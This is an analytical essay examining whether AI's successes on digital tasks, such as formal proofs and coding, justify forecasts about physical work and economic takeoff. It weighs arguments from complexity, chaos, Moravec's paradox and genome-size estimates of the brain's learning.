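# From digital tasks to the physical world: the materialist objection to AI forecasts

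## The objection and the forecasts it is aimed at

The materialist objection is that the performance of artificial intelligence (AI) on digital tasks is a poor guide to what it can do in physical environments, where work involves lifting, cutting, pouring or building. The objection is aimed at forecasts that AI will soon transform the whole economy, which many forecasters base on what AI systems have achieved in mathematics, programming and other work on a computer.

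The objection has no settled name, and the people who raise it rarely call themselves materialists. "Materialist" here refers to physical matter, but in arguments about AI the word usually refers to a theory of mind. Mind Matters (2024), for example, used it for the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's assumption that a computer program can become conscious. The objection is compatible with that assumption, since a person can accept that minds can run on computers and still doubt that such a mind will soon be plumbing bathrooms. Versions of the same doubt appear under other titles, such as the essay *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*.

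The doubt is persuasive because AI progress looked so lopsided in 2026. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he found it working with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that month Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model had taken 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite the known proof so that a computer can check it.

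AI also improved quickly at coding. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for adapting AI models. It randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times on that one task.

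None of this required physical movement. The technology writer Steve Newman had argued in September, in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, that virtually all visible AI progress is in knowledge work, meaning activities that can take place inside a computer (Newman, 2026). The public can't try a robot the way it can try ChatGPT, so outsiders have to judge robots from demonstration videos, and a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. But Newman's claim is only about *visible* progress. Laboratories may have better robots than they show, and part of the contrast between knowledge work and robotics reflects what outsiders get to see.

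### Digital and physical tasks

A digital task is one whose inputs, actions and results all exist inside a computer, such as proving a theorem in Lean or fixing a program. A physical task is one whose success depends on a change in the material world, such as folding a shirt or running a laboratory assay.

A task can concern physical objects and still be digital. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) draws nearly the same line for AI systems and puts it at the interface: a program that recognizes a glass in a photograph is doing digital work. Another program may explain correctly how to pick the glass up and still be unable to estimate its weight, find a stable grip, detect that it is starting to slip, or adjust the pressure of the fingers. A physical task can also be done without a robot. One of the monograph's examples is a learned controller that adjusts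 magnets to shape the hot plasma inside a tokamak, an experimental fusion device. This task is physical because the controller succeeds only if the plasma responds as intended.

Most jobs mix digital and physical tasks. A surgeon can read scans, plan an operation and write notes on a computer, but also has to physically operate on the patient. A pharmacist checks new prescriptions against a patient's other medicines, but also measures out drugs and gives vaccinations. A lawyer's work is much more digital, since searching case law and drafting contracts take up a good part of the week. Lawyers do sometimes walk through a disputed building or stand beside a client in court, though courtroom work is difficult more because of the other people involved than because of its physical demands.

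This mixture affects how to read claims that AI has reached human level. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's model to be "almost" there by that standard. Mollick adds that the definition leaves out interaction with the physical world and with other people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is just one task among many.

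### How forecasts extrapolate

Extrapolating a capability means taking what AI systems can do now, and how fast that has been changing, and assuming the pattern holds for cases nobody has observed yet. A forecaster can extrapolate forward in time on the same kind of task, such as from this year's programming to next year's, or sideways to a different kind of task, such as from programming to plumbing. The materialist objection concerns the sideways step, which forecasters often take without saying so.

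*Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts two ways of making them. The economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from what AI systems had already done. In 2012 he asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, extended that pace, and estimated that getting there would take a century or more. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil instead worked from first principles. In 1999 he estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second, combined this with the historical growth of computer power, and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

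Forecasts of *output* estimate how much more an economy will produce. Erdil works through one by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Language models could automate tasks that account for about 20% of US wages, and about 23% of those would be profitable to automate, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks. Automation saves about 30% of labour costs on these tasks, and labour is about half of their total cost, so costs fall by 15% and productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives roughly 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure of 0.7% over ten years. The result depends heavily on the 20%, which is an assumption about AI's capabilities. Acemoglu in effect holds the range of tasks open to AI fixed, and Erdil objects that ten years of progress will widen it a great deal. The materialist objection applies to forecasts that let the share rise towards 100% because AI did well on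 digital tasks. It has little force against an estimate like Acemoglu's, which counts almost no physical work.

Forecasts of *takeoff* concern a period in which AI progress speeds itself up and changes the world far faster than in the past. Newman describes the version common in San Francisco, in which AI in data centres takes over intellectual labour and AI in humanoid bodies takes over physical labour. Because that labour includes building more robots, growth becomes an "explosion". Another version needs no robots at the start. *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* disputes a thought experiment in which artificial scientists redesign themselves to be a million times faster and a million times more intelligent, until an hour of their work produces a century of progress. That conclusion follows only if the pace of science and technology depends solely on the supply of reasoning.

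### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the objection runs as follows.

1. AI's record of success is mostly digital.
2. Physical tasks lack features that made this success possible.
3. Skill at digital tasks does not make up for that lack.
4. Large economic effects, and takeoff, depend on physical tasks.

Therefore, forecasts drawn from digital results overstate how fast AI will change the world, or how much.

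The claim about AI's record is the easiest to accept, but AI has not yet mastered digital work, as the Remote Labor Index shows. This test, by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects from the platform Upwork, in 23 fields that include 3D modelling, architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), human professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and the score is the share of projects that pass. The best AI agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Fable 5 scored 16.1% by July 2026, partly because a second AI agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs.

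So in July the best AI agent still failed at more than 80% of these projects, and physical work wasn't the obstacle, because the client sends files and gets files back. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, got a similar result when it tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average against the standards the institute sets for people. In a later round that included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, none of six models met the institute's standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Some of the gap between AI's famous results and its economic effects therefore comes from failures at digital work. But the best score on the client projects rose from 2.5% to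 16.1% in about eight months, so a low score in robotics today may not mean a low score next year.

Newman points to the lack of data for physical tasks. Language models learned from the web and a substantial fraction of all the books ever written, but nobody had built up a comparable stock of recorded hand movements. *Physical AI* adds that physical tasks have no restart button. A program can return a simulated episode to a saved state, but a spilled chemical or a contaminated sample may be impossible to recover. Physical work is also slower to check. Within about a day of Alpöge's release, dozens of people had compiled the same proof and several independent programs had verified it, but no one can copy a hip operation and check it that way. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes a related point about games. An AI that learns chess or Go trains in the same simulated world in which it will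 later play, and can go through millions of rounds there, while a robot that learns in a simulator then meets situations its programmers never thought of.

One reader of that essay replied that people learn from far less data than language models do, which proves that more efficient methods exist. If developers find such methods, the shortage of physical data will matter much less. The essay's author answered that evolution may have given the brain a head start, in which case childhood is only part of its training, but neither of them had a way to settle the question.

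The third premise, that digital skill does not make up for what is missing, is the most contested. Digital models have clearly learned something about the physical world, and *Physical AI* warns against claiming otherwise. It cites RT-2, a system that coped better with unfamiliar situations because its training combined images and text with demonstrations by robots. This is direct evidence that digital learning can help with physical work, although RT-2 still needed the robot demonstrations. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a group that probes what the company's models can do, has tested Claude on simple control problems such as balancing an upside-down pendulum, which it believes require the kind of reasoning about cause and motion that physical skill builds on. But the pendulum is simulated, so balancing it is a digital task by the definitions above, and success does not show how the same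 model would do with a real one.

The objection needs its last premise because if AI could multiply economic output or set off a takeoff through software alone, the forecasts would still stand even if the other three premises were true. The argument that physical work matters rests largely on the need for experiments. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* grants that AI will produce many good hypotheses, but argues that testing them takes real-world time that no amount of thought can remove. Running many copies of an AI in parallel helps, but each copy still has to wait for its own measurement to finish.

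Even someone who grants all four premises can resist the conclusion. Digital skill might fail to carry over and physical skill might still arrive quickly in another way, for instance if companies record huge amounts of robot data. To justify the word "overstate", the objector has to argue that no such alternative exists. The conclusion also covers only forecasts drawn from digital results, which excludes Kurzweil's forecast and Erdil's own estimate. Erdil reasons that a machine could match the brain at any cognitive task given enough computing power, a good enough learning algorithm and as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime. He puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 10% or more. He thinks developers can already supply the data for most tasks, so an objector would have to challenge that claim and ask whether "most" includes tasks that depend on touch and force.

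### Three versions of the objection

People who make this argument can mean quite different things by it, and the difference matters for what a forecaster should do in response.

The *impossibility version* is the claim that AI cannot master physical work. If true, it would permanently cap AI's effects. It is hard to defend, because humans are physical systems that do physical work, and a defender would have to explain why no machine could ever do the same. Strong sceptics tend to claim less. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that *today's* humanoid robots will not learn dexterity, and he regards humanlike manipulation as the key to their making economic sense. His argument is bad news for the companies that build them, but it does not rule out other machines or methods.

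The *lag version* is the claim that AI will master physical work much later than digital work. A forecaster who accepts it would move the dates for physical work later, by an amount that depends on what robots still lack. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes much longer. The lag could therefore run to decades if dexterous robots need an idea that nobody has had yet, but Brooks's figure does not apply if they need only more data and better hands. The figure also describes research at the pace of human researchers, which AI may change.

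The *evidence version* is the claim that digital results are weak evidence about physical work either way. It affects a forecast differently from the lag version, although it sounds like a milder form of it and people often confuse the two. Having less evidence makes a forecaster less certain but does not, by itself, make the expected date later.

Suppose a forecaster looks only at robots and estimates that they will be able to do most physical work in about ten years, with an 80% range from 3 to 36 years. These invented numbers assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of years, with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster then adds AI's digital record, which also suggests ten years, and treats it as twice as precise (a standard deviation of 0.5). The 80% range narrows to between 6 and 18 years, and the chance that capable robots arrive within five years drops from 24% to 6%.

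If an objector then persuades the forecaster that the digital record is irrelevant, the forecaster has to remove that signal from the forecast. The middle estimate stays at ten years. The chance of a wait longer than twenty years rises from 6% to 24%, as the objector might have hoped, but the chance of robots within five years rises too.

The middle estimate does not change in this example because the two lines of evidence agreed. If the digital record had pointed to an earlier date than the evidence from robots, dropping it would move the forecast later. An objector who argues for a later date therefore has to produce evidence from robots that supports it.

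The early side of the range has some historical support. Erdil reproduces a table from 2016 in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. Erdil argues more generally that people who extrapolate from current abilities have mostly expected too little. These surprises all came in digital work, so they are weak grounds for expecting the same from robots, but they do show that forecasters can underestimate the speed of progress even when they stay close to what they can observe.

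## What it means to say the physical world is more complex

People who raise the materialist objection often explain it by saying that the physical world is more complex than anything inside a computer. "Complex" can mean that a system has very many possible states, that a problem takes an enormous amount of computation, that small errors grow until prediction fails, or that a situation has no fixed rules. A kind of complexity can explain why AI would do well on a computer and badly in a kitchen only if it is common in physical tasks, rare in digital ones, and harder for machines to handle than for people. People already do physical work, so a limit that applied equally to machines and people would cap what a superhuman AI could achieve but wouldn't stop an ordinary robot from replacing a plumber.

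### The number of possible states

Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, has about 10^170 legal positions. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no computer could examine more than a tiny fraction of those positions. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, nevertheless beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It had learned to recognize promising moves and could ignore nearly all the others.

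George Hotz, a programmer who founded a driver-assistance company and blogs as geohot (2023), doubts that this success carries over to the wider world. He asks readers to imagine filling the universe with as many tiny Go boards as will fit, and concludes that the universe differs from Go in kind and not only in number. But he also points out that Go programs work at the level of stones, and almost nothing that predicts the world works at the level of atoms. This weakens his first point, because a plumber doesn't need to know where the atoms in a pipe are.

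Digital tasks can have far more states than Go. A one-megabyte file holds 8 million bits, so it can take 2^8,000,000 forms, or about 10^2,400,000. Human and AI programmers work on files of that size while considering only a handful of these possibilities.

Weather forecasting shows that AI can also cope with a huge number of possible states in the physical world. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that forecasting from past data would require about 10^30 years of records. The studies behind such estimates assumed that a forecaster would search the archive for a day closely resembling today and predict whatever came next. The atmosphere has so many possible states that a close match almost never turns up. Today's AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records and rival the best physics-based models. They learn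 a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next, so they don't need a matching day, and they can apply what happened in one region to similar events in another.

### Computational hardness

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. If a problem with N parts takes 2^N steps, each extra part doubles the work. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need 13 days for 50 parts and about 40 trillion years for 100.

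In two guest posts on another novelist's blog, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used this idea to argue against forecasts of a sudden takeoff. Hertling (2014) praised and then disputed the posts in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the argument at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Chemists have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s, and the simulations are still hard, even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power. The fastest and least accurate methods still take work that grows with the square of the problem's size. The work grows exponentially for exact models of quantum systems and for some important cases of protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes on its three-dimensional shape.

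Naam suspected that designing a better mind is hard in the same way. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence aimed at, a team with an intelligence of 1 might build an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI does twice the team's work in the same time, so it can build an AI with an intelligence of 2.8. The next one reaches 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. Gwern objects that this assumes a fixed amount of computation, when an AI could acquire more computers. Naam never argued that smarter-than-human machines are impossible. In an interview for Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* he said he was completely convinced that they are possible in principle, but thought they were much further off than enthusiasts believe.

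Gwern's main reply is that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical work rarely requires either. One of Naam's examples was the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. In the worst case, the computation required grows extremely fast as cities are added, but programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. For 1.9 million places around the world, they have found a route at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. People can also make a problem easier, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor to guide a robot that navigates poorly.

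Small advantages can also matter a lot in competition. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The gap in their ratings implies Komodo would win about 94% of games, and therefore 99.8% of five-game matches. So even if hardness limited an AI to a slight lead over people on each task, the AI could win nearly every contest that depended on many such tasks.

Formal hardness doesn't distinguish physical tasks from digital ones either. Go and finding mathematical proofs are both formally hard, yet AI does both very well. Some questions have no general method of solution. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes physicists finding such limits in ordinary physical systems, but mathematicians and computer scientists had long known of them in their own fields. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes,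 notes that these limits plausibly apply to brains as much as to computers, and that a machine only needs better rules of thumb than ours to outperform us.

Protein folding itself became the best-known counterexample to Naam. Future Timeline's *50-year mystery of protein folding solved by AI* (2020) reported on 30 November that DeepMind had solved it. DeepMind had entered its program AlphaFold in a long-running competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. For many of the proteins, AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

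AlphaFold succeeded by learning how amino-acid sequences relate to finished protein shapes, rather than by simulating the atoms of a folding protein. Biologists therefore didn't need the exact calculation that Naam had called intractable, though he may well have been right that it is out of reach. AlphaFold could learn this relationship because natural proteins are not the worst cases of the folding problem. Most fold within milliseconds or seconds, far too quickly to pass through every possible shape.

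An objector can also cite AlphaFold. The program learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories have been filling since the early 1970s. By the early 2020s it held around 194,000 structures, which researchers had determined with slow, expensive methods that use X-rays, magnetic resonance and electron microscopes. Predicting a structure is also a digital task by the definitions used here, since the program turns a sequence into a set of coordinates. AlphaFold therefore shows that AI can master a digital problem about matter after people have spent half a century doing the physical experiments. Where nobody has built a comparable archive, an AI may have to wait for one, which is a reason to expect a lag.

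### Chaos

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical beginnings lead to very different outcomes. If the initial error is δ₀ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is δ₀e^(λt). A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Solving for that moment gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

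Because the length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, much better measurement extends it by relatively little. Suppose errors double every 2 days, so that λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds ln 10 ÷ 0.35, or about 6.6 days, to the forecast. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 days.

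Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, use this result to argue that some abilities have a low limit, however intelligent the agent is. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, gives an example. A ball bounces without friction between three discs, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. Because the discs are round, a ball that arrives slightly off its expected path leaves at a slightly different angle. The error then widens on the way to the next disc, growing by a factor of at least 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5 per bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough for the ball to miss a disc. Aiming ten times more precisely would extend the prediction by only 1.4 bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out aiming much more finely than the width of an atom.

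Chaos does separate physical from digital tasks. If a programmer builds the same pinball table in software and starts it twice from the same stored numbers, the ball takes the same path both times, because the initial error is zero. Nobody can measure a real ball that exactly. But chaos limits people just as much. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that arguments from chaos prove too much, because if unpredictability made effective planning impossible, it would rule out human achievements too. An objector would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns, leaving little for a better mind to discover. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this. They accept that many tasks could be done much better than humans do them, and that the average behaviour of a chaotic system is often predictable when its exact path isn't.

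The weather is the classic chaotic system, and AI has become good at forecasting it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables in forecasts of up to 15 days. For rain and snow, this gives forecasters up to one extra day. The AI system also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, though it tends to underestimate their strength. These improvements are valuable, but they fit the formula, since a 15% reduction in errors that double every 2 days is worth about half a day.

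Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at roughly two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge that figure. They adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, so that its forecasts best matched the weather that actually occurred in 2020. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. Real forecasters couldn't make these adjustments, because they don't know the outcome in advance. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments had compensated for faults in GraphCast.

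Another reason for caution about the 27.5 days is that the formula assumes errors of all sizes grow at the same rate. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, so extra precision helps even less. AI models mostly lack this behaviour. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four leading models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. A model without that growth is weak evidence that the real atmosphere can be predicted a month ahead.

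The missing physics may be why these models forecast so well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared official versions of Pangu-Weather that advance the weather in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, in that small errors grew quickly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop could come from feeding the model's output back into it 24 times as often. But the researchers found the same pattern in a simple artificial system, where networks given every detail forecast the large-scale behaviour about seven times worse than networks given only the coarse picture. They argue that a network can learn the average effect of fast, small-scale motion without inheriting the errors that such motion amplifies. The missing physics may also be why AI weather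 models are known to forecast unprecedented extremes poorly.

Critics of the argument from chaos also reply that an agent doesn't have to predict what it can control. For example, Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up particular ramps to keep it away from the parts of the board where its path is chaotic. A commenter on the pinball essay adds that experts can keep a ball in play for days.

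The formula shows why this works. An agent that can correct the ball's path only has to predict it until the next correction. An error of 1 mm grows to about 5 mm after one bounce, and if a device nudges the ball back then, the agent never has to predict the twelfth bounce. The same discussion gives the example of the hot plasma in a tokamak, which would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems didn't hold it in place. An upside-down pendulum will even stay upright without a sensor if a motor shakes its pivot quickly enough. Speed, force and good predictions can partly replace one another, so a fast machine can work with a crude model.

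This reply answers the objection for most manual work, since a person folding a shirt or tightening a pipe can watch the result and adjust. It is much weaker for the weather, because nobody has a machine that can steer a hurricane. The commenter suggests using taxes and insurance to discourage people from living on exposed coasts, which would reduce the damage but not control the storm. Control also requires fast sensors and strong motors, which an AI doesn't get by reasoning. An objector can therefore accept the reply and still expect a lag while engineers build the equipment.

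### Systems with no fixed rules

Go has a fixed board, fixed pieces and fixed rules. A street has none of these, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith of the University at Buffalo think the difference is decisive. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, distinguish between "logic systems", which include everything engineers build, and "complex systems", which include the weather, animals and human societies. They name three differences:

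- A logic system has a fixed set of variables. In a complex system new ones can appear, as when a child learns to swim.
- Over a long enough time, a logic system passes through its possible states in regular proportions, so a long record of it is representative. A complex system is erratic, like children in a playground, and its past is not a fair sample of its future.
- A logic system works the same way wherever it is, within limits. A complex system changes with its surroundings.

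They argue that an intelligent agent has to act in an open environment, where complex systems dominate. To build the agent, engineers need a mathematical model of how it will interact with its surroundings. An explicit model needs a fixed set of variables, and a model that learns from data needs a representative sample. Complex systems provide neither, so engineers can't build an agent that copes with them. By their standard, a self-driving car is an agent and would be expected to fail. An assembly-line robot doesn't count as an agent because its environment is closed. They don't expect machines to match even an insect unless mathematics and physics change fundamentally.

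The argument distinguishes closed settings from open ones, but the materialist objection needs a distinction between digital tasks and physical ones. Some physical settings, such as assembly lines, are closed, and online conversation is open even though it is digital. Landgrebe and Smith themselves used conversation as an example. They argued that recorded conversations can never be adequate training data, so a machine trained on them would soon fail in ways no person would. Language models, which learn from such records, now hold long conversations on almost any subject. These models still make strange mistakes, as Landgrebe and Smith predicted, but not so many that people have stopped using them. Landgrebe and Smith have since responded that chatbots only calculate likely sequences of symbols and don't understand them. Even if that is right, economic forecasts depend on whether machines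 can do jobs, and a machine can do a job without understanding it.

The weather is a fairer test, because it is physical and Landgrebe and Smith list it as a complex system. They are right that forecasts are never accurate over longer periods. Over shorter periods, though, a model trained on past weather beats one that engineers built from the laws of physics, so an imperfect sample of a complex system can still be useful. Trained models have trouble with unprecedented extremes, as Landgrebe and Smith's argument implies they would, and a robot in an open environment might have similar trouble with events missing from its training.

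Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reviews the book-length version of the argument, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He objects that the book shows at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics. To prove more, it would have to rule out every kind of model that anyone might yet invent. He also thinks the book sets the standard too high when it calls for self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, since human drivers don't have that either. Rapaport would judge self-driving cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some of those accidents are of a new kind.

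Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever asked for perfection. They say that nobody can model even a parrot's response to a new situation, at any level of exactness, and that better engineering won't change this. But people cope with streets and playgrounds using only rough models of them, so a critic will ask why a machine can't. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain is itself a complex system and that no engineered system can do what it does. Their argument then depends on a claim about minds rather than on the complexity of the physical world, and someone who raises the materialist objection need not accept that claim.

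Hotz makes the more modest point that an open system like the world contains rival computers. In Go, the opponent's computer sits outside the game, and the board is too small to contain one. A model of the world has to include other computers, some of which may be modeling it in return. Hotz gives the example of someone who trains a large model on stock-market data and expects to be a billionaire by the end of the week. Hedge funds already do the same, so the plan works only for someone with more computing power than the rest of the market combined.

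Competition between strategic actors is a good reason to doubt that a single AI system could quickly outwit everyone else, unless it had most of the world's computing power. It doesn't suggest that machines will struggle with physical work, because the stock market involves such competition despite being almost entirely digital, while handling a shirt involves none. Rivalry between AI systems also doesn't protect human workers, because all of those systems may be better than the workers.

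### Impossibility or lag

AI has already succeeded at digital tasks that have vast numbers of states and are computationally hard, so neither property supports the impossibility version. Chaos does make some things impossible, such as forecasting the exact weather on a given day next year, but people can't do them either, and few jobs require them. Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out machines mastering physical work in general, and it does so by assuming that brains have an ability no machine can have.

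There is a better case that AI's progress on physical tasks will lag behind its progress on digital ones. An AI may have to wait for laboratories to collect measurements, for engineers to build faster sensors and stronger motors, or for robots to meet enough rare events to learn from them. How long each of these takes is a practical question that the theory of complexity can't settle.

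## Moravec's paradox: whether what is easy for people is hard for machines

The idea that physical skills are especially hard for machines is much older than language models. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Other researchers named this observation Moravec's paradox and usually shorten it to the rule that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

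Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, begins with a cautious reading of the rule, in which a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI. In that case, a forecaster can learn almost nothing about AI's ability to do plumbing from an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the evidence version of the materialist objection. A bolder reading is that tasks that are easier for people are harder for AI. Machines should then master plumbing later than theorems, which would support the lag version.

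### Moravec's explanation

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described the surprise that led to the paradox. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors survived by seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. These skills don't impress us because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it in absolute terms. William Shanks spent several years in the 19th century calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than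 a billion digits in a few months.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) pictures human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Social interaction can happen entirely through a keyboard, so Moravec's division between old and new skills only partly matches the division between physical and digital tasks.

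### Erdil's argument from the genome

Erdil thinks a skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore starts from the brain and asks what evolution could have put there.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one byte each, storing their strengths would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though at two bits per letter it would be 750. Either way, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. Erdil concludes that it holds a general layout, a method of learning and some basic instincts, and that the connections form during a person's life.

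He then estimates how much computation that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil treats each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation, which gives the brain 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second. By age 30 a person has lived about a billion seconds, so the total is 10^23 to 10^25 operations. By late 2024 the leading AI systems had used as much computation or more in training, on far more data than any person sees.

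In Erdil's framework, performance depends on computation, data and algorithms. If AI has at least as much computation and data as the brain but people still do many tasks better, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks. It doesn't have better algorithms for everything, since a mid-sized language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them.

Erdil argues that the brain's algorithms should be best at tasks that have been under strong selection for a long time. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. Human reasoning is too recent. Erdil admits that his argument assumes there was room for improvement. If evolution had produced nearly perfect limb control early on, the extra time would have added little.

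### Learned or inherited

The genome's small size doesn't have to lead to Erdil's conclusion. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from the same mismatch and argues that the genome stores most animal behaviour in compressed form, as rules for wiring up the brain, rather than leaving it to be learned. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, so even an excellent learning algorithm would have little time to work.

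Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether such compression is possible. They trained an artificial network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to read handwritten digits, and it reached 98% accuracy. They then trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to regenerate those numbers. Without further training, the regenerated network read 94% of digits correctly. The researchers estimate that the human cortex would need compression of 100,000 to a million times, so the experiment supports the principle only on a small scale. In another test, with photographs, the compressed network started out better than an untrained one but didn't learn any faster.

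If Zador is right, the brain begins life with knowledge that evolution gathered over hundreds of millions of years, which Erdil's 10^23 to 10^25 operations leave out. Skills that evolved long ago would still be the hard ones for machines, but engineers would lack knowledge rather than an algorithm, so they would not have to wait for a discovery that nobody can date. They could collect the knowledge once and copy it into every robot, an advantage over animals that Moravec pointed out in 1998. How far Zador's argument applies to human hands is uncertain, because people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

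### The gap between typical and best performers

Erdil also proposes a way to rank tasks without studying the brain. The wider the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, the sooner AI should automate the task. Nearly everyone is highly capable at skills that evolution has strongly favoured, but people differ much more at newer ones. Erdil suggests that some people could easily be ten times as productive as others in mathematical research. This ranking reverses the usual view of difficulty, because people tend to judge a task by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, which makes chess look harder than walking.

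On this basis he expected AI to take over the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and parts of senior management. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs longer. He thought working in person wasn't enough to protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists work in person but don't need much dexterity.

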